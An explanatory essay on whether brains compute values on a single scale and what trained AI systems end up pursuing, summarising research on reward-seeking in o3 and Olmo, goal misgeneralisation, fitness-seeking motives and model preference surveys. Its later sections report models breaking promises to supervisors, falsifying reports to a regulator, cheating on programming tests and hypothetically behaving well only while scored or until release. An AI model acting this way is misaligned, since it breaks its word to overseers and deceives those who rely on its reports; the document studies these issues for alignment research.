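### Whether the brain uses a single scale

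The delivery robot trades off injuries against late parcels at an exact rate. People might do the same if their brains assign every option a value on one scale. Many neuroscientists think brains do this, and that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, computes the values.

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv doubt that people need to calculate the value of each option to choose between them. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if they are thirsty, or the car if they have a journey to make. People looking for a flat often compare all the options on price, then on size, and so on, without giving each flat an overall score.

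The recordings are also ambiguous. In one early study, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That response looks like the result of comparing the rewards rather than a value used to compare them. Some neurons fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relationship with value. With only three or four options in an experiment, some neurons would seem to track value even if the region encoded only the identity of each option.

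Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn directly what to choose. In one experiment they cite, people learned which of two options won more often, and which of another two lost less often. Later they had to choose between the worse of the two winning options and the better of the two losing ones. They tended to pick the losing option, although the winning one was clearly worth more. This makes sense if they had learned which option to choose in each pair rather than what each option was worth.

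Defenders of a common scale have several replies. Sripada, in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, distinguishes a scale the brain uses while learning from one it uses while deciding, so evidence against one needn't count against the other. Fox and Loewenstein argue that learning directly what to choose still uses value. And the gambles on 0.1 or 1.2 ml of a drink show that dopamine responses can match the utilities implied by an animal's choices. But those rewards differed only in amount, so they provide little evidence about how an animal compares a drink with company or safety.

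Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.1 ml offers much as they do to a single 0.2 ml offer. As of 2021, they knew of nobody who had tried this. If they are right, a person who says how many late parcels an injury is worth may be working out a rate for the first time rather than reporting one she already had. That would help explain why people give inconsistent answers and make gaps in their preferences unsurprising, but it wouldn't mean that all rates are equally good.

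### Reward from bodily need

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reinforcement learning tries to explain why cheese is rewarding to a mouse in the first place. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, explain that the animal has a set point for each need, such as a certain level of water, and that anything that brings it closer to its set points is rewarding. If θ<sub>i</sub> is the current level of need *i* and θ<sub>i</sub>\* is its set point, a simple version measures the distance as

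$$\delta = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2}$$

and the reward for a step is the amount by which the distance falls:

$$R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food, so its distance from having enough of both is 5. A unit of food would reduce this distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76, while a unit of water would bring a reward of only 0.53. After eating three units of food, the animal is still 3 units short of water but only 1 unit short of food. Now a unit of water would bring a reward of 0.93 and a unit of food only 0.16. The animal switches to drinking without having to learn that water has become more valuable.

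Like the rewards for changes in utility that Bowling and colleagues used, these rewards add up to the overall change, here the starting distance minus the final distance. So if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an animal that maximises its total reward will behave just like one trying to meet its needs. The theory therefore doesn't support the motive claim, because reward can measure progress towards a goal without being the goal.

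It also provides priorities that nobody chose, but they depend on the units. If we halve the unit for water, the same animal is 6 units short of water and 4 short of food, and the same drink supplies 2 units. The drink now brings a reward of 1.55 and the food 0.50, so water comes first. The engineer had the same problem with minutes and near misses. Evolution presumably fixed the scale for water and food by eliminating animals whose scale was badly wrong, but as with the salmon, that doesn't justify the scale.

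Need doesn't fully explain what animals do, either. Animals keep eating after researchers have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which doesn't nourish them. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals do some things only because they like them.

### Goals that make outcomes rewarding

Juechems and Summerfield think people also acquire set points for things like professional status and moral worth. In a study by Juechems and colleagues, people ran a virtual zoo and earned money based on the number of lions or elephants they had, whichever was lower. Someone with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. A third lion would raise that to 3, but four more elephants would add nothing. People's choices depended about equally on the numbers on offer and on which animal they were short of. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex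 tracked how far a choice evened up the numbers, regardless of the total number of animals.

This is evidence that the brain can treat the same lion as more or less rewarding depending on the goal. But the researchers set that goal by paying for it, and Juechems and Summerfield admit that expressing both animals' value in money limits what we can conclude.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, tested whether reaching a goal is rewarding apart from the points it earns. They reanalysed data from 800 people who had learned to choose between pairs of symbols. A win was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol in each pair won 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. People then chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better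 symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They picked the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent of the time.

In Molinaro and Collins's model, the reward a person learns from is

$$\omega \times \text{goal reached} + (1-\omega) \times \text{points}$$

where the goal is to pick the best option available. They estimated that ω averaged 0.56. For illustration, suppose that reaching the goal is worth 10 points and that a symbol reaches it whenever it wins. The better symbol from the 1-point pair is then worth 0.56 × 7.5 + 0.44 × 0.75, or about 4.5, and the worse one from the 10-point pair is worth 2.5. So the model predicts the mistake.

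A rival explanation is that people rescale outcomes to the range on offer, so that 1 out of 1 feels like 10 out of 10. This predicts the same mistake without appealing to goals. The goal model fitted more people best than any other model, but still only about 34 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for rescaling. Other models, some much simpler, fitted the rest. Molinaro and Collins also ran a new experiment to separate the two explanations, and the goal model did better both there and when they repeated it. However, their model adds goals to external rewards rather than replacing them.

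### Where the goals come from

Juechems and Summerfield point out that if goals determine what is rewarding, it would be circular to explain those goals by reward. Evolution can supply a set point for the body's water level, but not for becoming a lawyer. They suggest that some goals begin as means to simpler ones and others come from friends or advertising. They say they don't know how people set goals, and think the process is probably "at least partly arbitrary".

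They seem to mean that such goals are contingent. A student who chose law because her friends did could easily have chosen medicine. But she might have found good reasons for her choice since then, and she might keep to it after learning what led her to it.

Sripada proposes that new goals arise from innate likings. In his example, a boy watches the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with his father and friends. He innately likes company and displays of athletic skill, and through these likings he becomes attached to the team. After that, the team's success is itself rewarding. This would explain how someone can acquire a final goal through learning, since the grown man may care whether the team wins even when he watches alone. The proposal preserves much of the training claim, but it requires that the innate likings came first.

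Sripada also argues that nobody can learn a different basis for these attachments. An agent whose reward function puts cheese above grapes will choose cheese, as long as it knows what it is doing and makes no mistakes. It could revise its reward function only by some higher standard, and that standard would have to be given in advance too. People can start with poor beliefs and still reach the truth, given enough evidence, which might suggest that they could correct a reward function the same way. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to an agent's estimates of value, which do change. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

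This is a good argument about reinforcement learners as Sripada defines them, but he says it is an open question whether people fit that definition. A fixed reward function could also allow much change. He considers an agent rewarded for doing whatever morality requires. It might begin by deceiving people when that suits it, then reason that it couldn't will everyone to do the same, and stop. Another agent, rewarded for doing whatever serves its own interests, could follow the same reasoning and go on deceiving people.

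## What trained AI systems turn out to pursue

AI developers can usually look up a system's reward function because they built it, whereas neuroscientists have to infer a rat's from what the rat does and how its brain responds. Developers can also copy a system, compare it at different stages of training and change what it believes. This makes it easier to find out whether a system that learned from reward comes to want reward, wants something else, or has no stable wants.

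### Running past the coin

One early result came from an agent trained on a simple video game. It received a reward for collecting a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and several co-authors tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else, and it often ran straight past the coin to the right-hand end.

As in Turner's example of the red object, the agent ended up pursuing something that had only accompanied its reward. But this is weak evidence about smarter systems, because such a small network probably had no concept of reward to pursue. Language models, by contrast, have been trained on a lot of text about how developers train and grade them.

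The designers could have corrected the agent by moving the coin in some of the training levels, since running right would then have earned less. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this remedy may fail against reward-seeking. A model that works out what its grader rewards will go to the coin wherever the designers put it. It earns full reward every time, so training has no error to correct.

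### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically. Occasionally, what the grader rewards differs by accident from what the developers want. Someone asked one model for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

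Researchers can't rely on prompts like this, because a model may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, with about 4,600 documents for each belief. A document might report that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to programs with single quotation marks than to those with double ones, a choice that doesn't affect how a program runs. No document was supposed to show an AI system acting on a grader's preference, because a model might simply have copied that behavior.

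Changing only a model's belief about the grader wasn't enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes single quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and adopt them to please users. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leaders must support European law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore taught each model that the grader wanted one thing and another party wanted the opposite, then taught a second copy of the same model the reverse.

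Let *f* be a feature of the model's output, *G* the grader and *D* the other party. If *R*(*G<sub>f</sub>*, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) is how often *f* appears when the model believes that the grader prefers *f* and the other party doesn't, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the copy that believes the grader likes single quotation marks uses them in 80 per cent of its programs, and the other copy uses them in 30 per cent. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be zero if the model ignored both parties, and negative if it followed the other party. Because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further, the researchers usually convert each rate *R* to log-odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting.

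### The grader's growing influence on o3

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. These versions had received reinforcement learning to make them more capable but no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used. The researchers set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, an invented European law. To test each of the six pairs with three features of programming style and two opposite sets of beliefs, they had to train 36 copies at each stage.

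Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early stages to the late ones, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. If later models were simply better at absorbing the documents, all the gaps should have grown, so this result helps to rule out that explanation. The increase was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some other tests, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

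A model's choice of quotation marks may reveal little about what it cares about, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

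| | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believes the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | about 0.7 | about 4.2 |

The late model had broken promises at about the same high rate before reading any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a test that put pressure on the models to falsify reports to a regulator. A developer who saw the late model keeping its promises could therefore easily mistake this for a commitment to honesty, when the model would stop as soon as its beliefs about the grader changed.

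### Checking the method

A measure like this could point to the grader whatever model was tested. To check this, the researchers took gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and trained one version to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new disposition hadn't taken hold firmly. That is plausible, and the training did move the model towards users, but the result means that the method is better at detecting changes in whom a model favours than at identifying whom it ultimately sides with.

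They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds that this difference matches Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had adopted cheating. Cheating and reward-seeking are still distinct. A model might habitually skip difficult tests without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeking model might never cheat if it believed its grader would catch it.

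### A replication that found nothing

The increase may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication attempt that did not find the effect in Olmo 3, a model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

There are several possible explanations. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a range of tasks, for reward-seeking to develop. A less capable model may also have only a vague concept of a grader, in which case documents about the grader's preferences would have little effect. Or Olmo may not have recalled the false beliefs while working, a problem Højmark and colleagues found in some of their own tests. The training methods may also differ. For o3, the researchers adjusted all the model's parameters, while vigji published adapters, small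 sets of extra parameters added to a model. But adapters can't be the whole explanation, because Højmark and colleagues used them successfully on gpt-oss-120b.

It is also possible that nothing went wrong and reinforcement learning just didn't make Olmo reward-seeking. The 2-point gap in the ordinary Kimi model shows how much models can vary. Together, the two studies make it likely that reinforcement learning *can* increase reward-seeking, but they don't show how often it does.

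### Whether o3 wanted reward

The late version of o3 fits the motive claim more closely than the agent that ran past the coin, but o3's behaviour has several possible explanations.

When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task done. This is evidence against the idea that it simply wanted to finish its tasks, as some of Turner's critics suspect of similar models.

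The model may also have treated the grader as the authority on what counts as doing well, as a student may take the marking scheme to define the assignment without wanting marks for their own sake. Or it may have had some other goal and wanted good marks so that training wouldn't change it. Højmark and colleagues count all such models as reward-seeking because their method can't distinguish between them. According to a discussion in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, people who first read o3's reasoning from the end of this training often concluded that it was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", meaning it cared only about the reward for its current task. If they were right, the motive claim was true of o3, at least while it was doing such tasks, but its choices fit the other explanations equally well.

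Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5. Steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So thoughts about the grader can affect a model's behaviour, as Turner allowed, and needn't be just phrasing copied from human writing. Even so, a thought can guide an action without being about what the agent ultimately wants, just as the delivery robot's map guides its driving without being its goal.

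### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study what determines whether training produces a reward-seeking system or one with useful habits. The model sorts a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice.

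A basic version of the mathematics follows from the policy-gradient rule. Let *p* be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, *s*<sub>1</sub> the average reward of those attempts, and *s*<sub>0</sub> the average reward of the rest. The total to be maximised is *ps*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*)*s*<sub>0</sub>. If θ is the log-odds of *p*, then training changes θ in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(s_1 - s_0)$$

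Reasoning about reward therefore becomes more common only while it gets more reward than the alternative, and it spreads slowly when it is rare. At a share of one in a thousand, the log-odds change about 250 times more slowly than at one half. In the meantime, ordinary skills may improve enough to remove its advantage.

Variety matters because skills specific to one task don't help much with others. Suppose a robot has 1,000 practice runs, and each run trains both its habits for that task and its ability to guess what the examiner wants. At first, both fail half the time. The habits' failure rate on a task halves with every 100 runs at that task. The failure rate for guessing halves only every 200 runs, but runs at any task count.

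| Number of different tasks | Failure rate of habits | Failure rate of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 25% | 1.6% |

Training favours the habits when there is one task but guessing when there are ten, although the robot has had no more practice overall. In simulations, *Physics of RL* also finds that enough variety in the training environments can make up for a system rarely reasoning about reward at first. Each tenfold drop in how often it initially does so multiplies the number of environments needed by roughly ten. If o3's training was more varied than Olmo's, that could also explain why they differ, but nobody has shown that it does.

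Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework called trait selection decomposition, which breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training so that researchers can measure them. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, verified the framework in experiments with several training procedures and models.

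The simplified model depends on assumptions that its author calls unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a system that is reasoning about reward. In reality, a model that works out that the examiner wants a working program still needs to be able to write one. One commenter pointed out that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skills in this way, training may do little to favour it. Another observed that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, but people don't call it reward-seeking.

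### Other motives that training would favour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argue that training selects for whatever motives lead to well-rewarded behaviour, which can be very different from one another. One AI might want reward. Another might want to influence which version of itself the company releases, and a third might want paperclips and earn high reward so that its developers leave that goal alone. A fourth, with a patchwork of narrower drives, could do just as well if each drive produced the right behaviour where it applied. As long as all four behave identically in training, it can't select one over the others on the basis of reward.

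Researchers use the term "fitness-seeking" for wanting whatever leads training to preserve and strengthen a pattern of behaviour. It covers wanting reward, wanting high scores, and wanting to be the version the company releases. These goals can lead to different behaviour later. A model that wants high scores may behave well for as long as someone is scoring it, while one that wants to be released may behave well only until its release.

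Trying to do what the user really wants is also a strategy that works on almost any task, so varied training alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness. Grading errors do, as Christiano points out, because an AI that tracks the grader then scores higher than one that tracks the user. Better graders would reduce that advantage, even if the training stayed just as varied.

If several motives would succeed equally well in training, the one a model ends up with may depend on which it tended to have before reinforcement learning. Developers have tried to influence this through inoculation prompting, in which they tell a model during training that it may cheat. They hope that any cheating will then strengthen its habit of following instructions and not its interest in reward. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that nobody can yet predict whether this will work, and that the training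 might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to situations that resemble the training. Puria also worries about removing general information about graders from what models learn. A model that follows automatic graders to the letter might then follow people just as literally, because it could no longer distinguish the two situations as clearly.

### Whether models have stable preferences

All these explanations assume that a model has some lasting motive. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and his co-authors looked for one by asking language models to choose between hundreds of outcomes, two at a time. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated utilities as varying randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses A over B is then

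$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every variance is 0.5 and A's average is 1 higher than B's, the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. If B's average is also 1 higher than C's, the model should choose A over C about 98 per cent of the time. A model whose choices are a jumble won't fit such predictions, so the quality of the fit is a measure of coherence.

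More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and their choices between gambles came closer to maximising expected utility. But coherent preferences aren't necessarily good. GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Its developers presumably never wrote a reward for that ranking, so if the preference is real, it is a by-product of training.

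Researchers dispute whether it is real. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in method greatly change the results of surveys of models' values. A model forced to choose between two lives also has no way to indicate that they matter equally, a problem Benavoli and colleagues raised about human judges. Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first. If a model always does this, asking each question in both orders will give every option a score of 50 per cent. That looks like perfect indifference, although the model may not have compared the options.

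This criticism casts more doubt on the precise exchange rates than on the broad finding. If the answers were just noise, they wouldn't become more coherent as models became more capable. But a model could also give coherent answers because it has learned how a certain kind of person would answer a survey. Anthropic has suggested thinking of a language model as an author who can write a vast range of characters, including the helpful assistant. On that view, a survey of the assistant measures that character's preferences, and the same network could produce another character with different preferences.

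Reinforcement learning may make this worse. *RL creates split personas* argues that a heavily trained model learns to adopt, in each context, the character most likely to earn reward there. This would explain why the same model can cheat on programming tasks and seem conscientious in conversation. The paper reports no new experiments, but Højmark and colleagues take a similar view. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain range of situations, and make no claim about how o3 behaves outside the situations they tested.

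People also behave differently at work and at home, and we don't conclude that they have no values. But a person can usually notice when the two conflict and has some reason to resolve it, because they have to live with both sets of choices. It isn't clear that anything similar pushes a model to reconcile its behavior in a programming test with its behavior in a chat. If nothing does, it may be more accurate to describe what a model pursues in a given setting than to describe its final goals.

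### A model that set its own reward

In all these cases, someone else decided what to reward. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, set its own rewards. The model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, it had to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria provided. In half the runs, Zhong told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, Zhong only asked for the reward.

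The training procedure compared 16 answers to the same question and strengthened those that scored above the group's average. If the model gave every answer a 9, nothing changed. If it gave one answer a 9 and the other fifteen an 8, the average was 8.06, so the procedure made the answer with the 9 more likely and the rest slightly less likely.

Zhong ran this 60 times. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but each ended somewhat differently. One version expressed love for the universe, another expressed loyalty to the Party, and a third produced strings of hyphenated words. Another learned to declare that its answer was complete, well structured and worth full marks. Many versions claimed to have feelings, which the original model had always denied, but many also answered yes to almost any question.

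Chance probably explains much of this variety. The model chooses its words partly at random, so different answers got high marks in different runs. Each run then strengthened whatever had scored well, and because the model also marked the answers, its standards could change along with them. Any final goals these models had were therefore contingent, since a different sequence of random numbers would have produced different ones. Zhong also found that most versions were consistent in what they said, which again suggests that consistency does little to determine what an agent values.

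This is not evidence that reflection leads agents in different directions. Zhong calls the experiment a toy project. The model was tiny by current standards, and Zhong had switched off its ability to reason before answering. It didn't have to defend its marks or answer objections, and it learned no new facts between marks. A man who examines his grudge against a neighbouring town asks where it came from and whether it still makes sense to him, but the model did nothing like this when it gave itself a 9.

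Anyone who tried the experiment with a thousand reflecting robots on real models would also have to avoid rewarding the models for their conclusions. Otherwise, the models might agree only because they had learned which conclusions earned reward.
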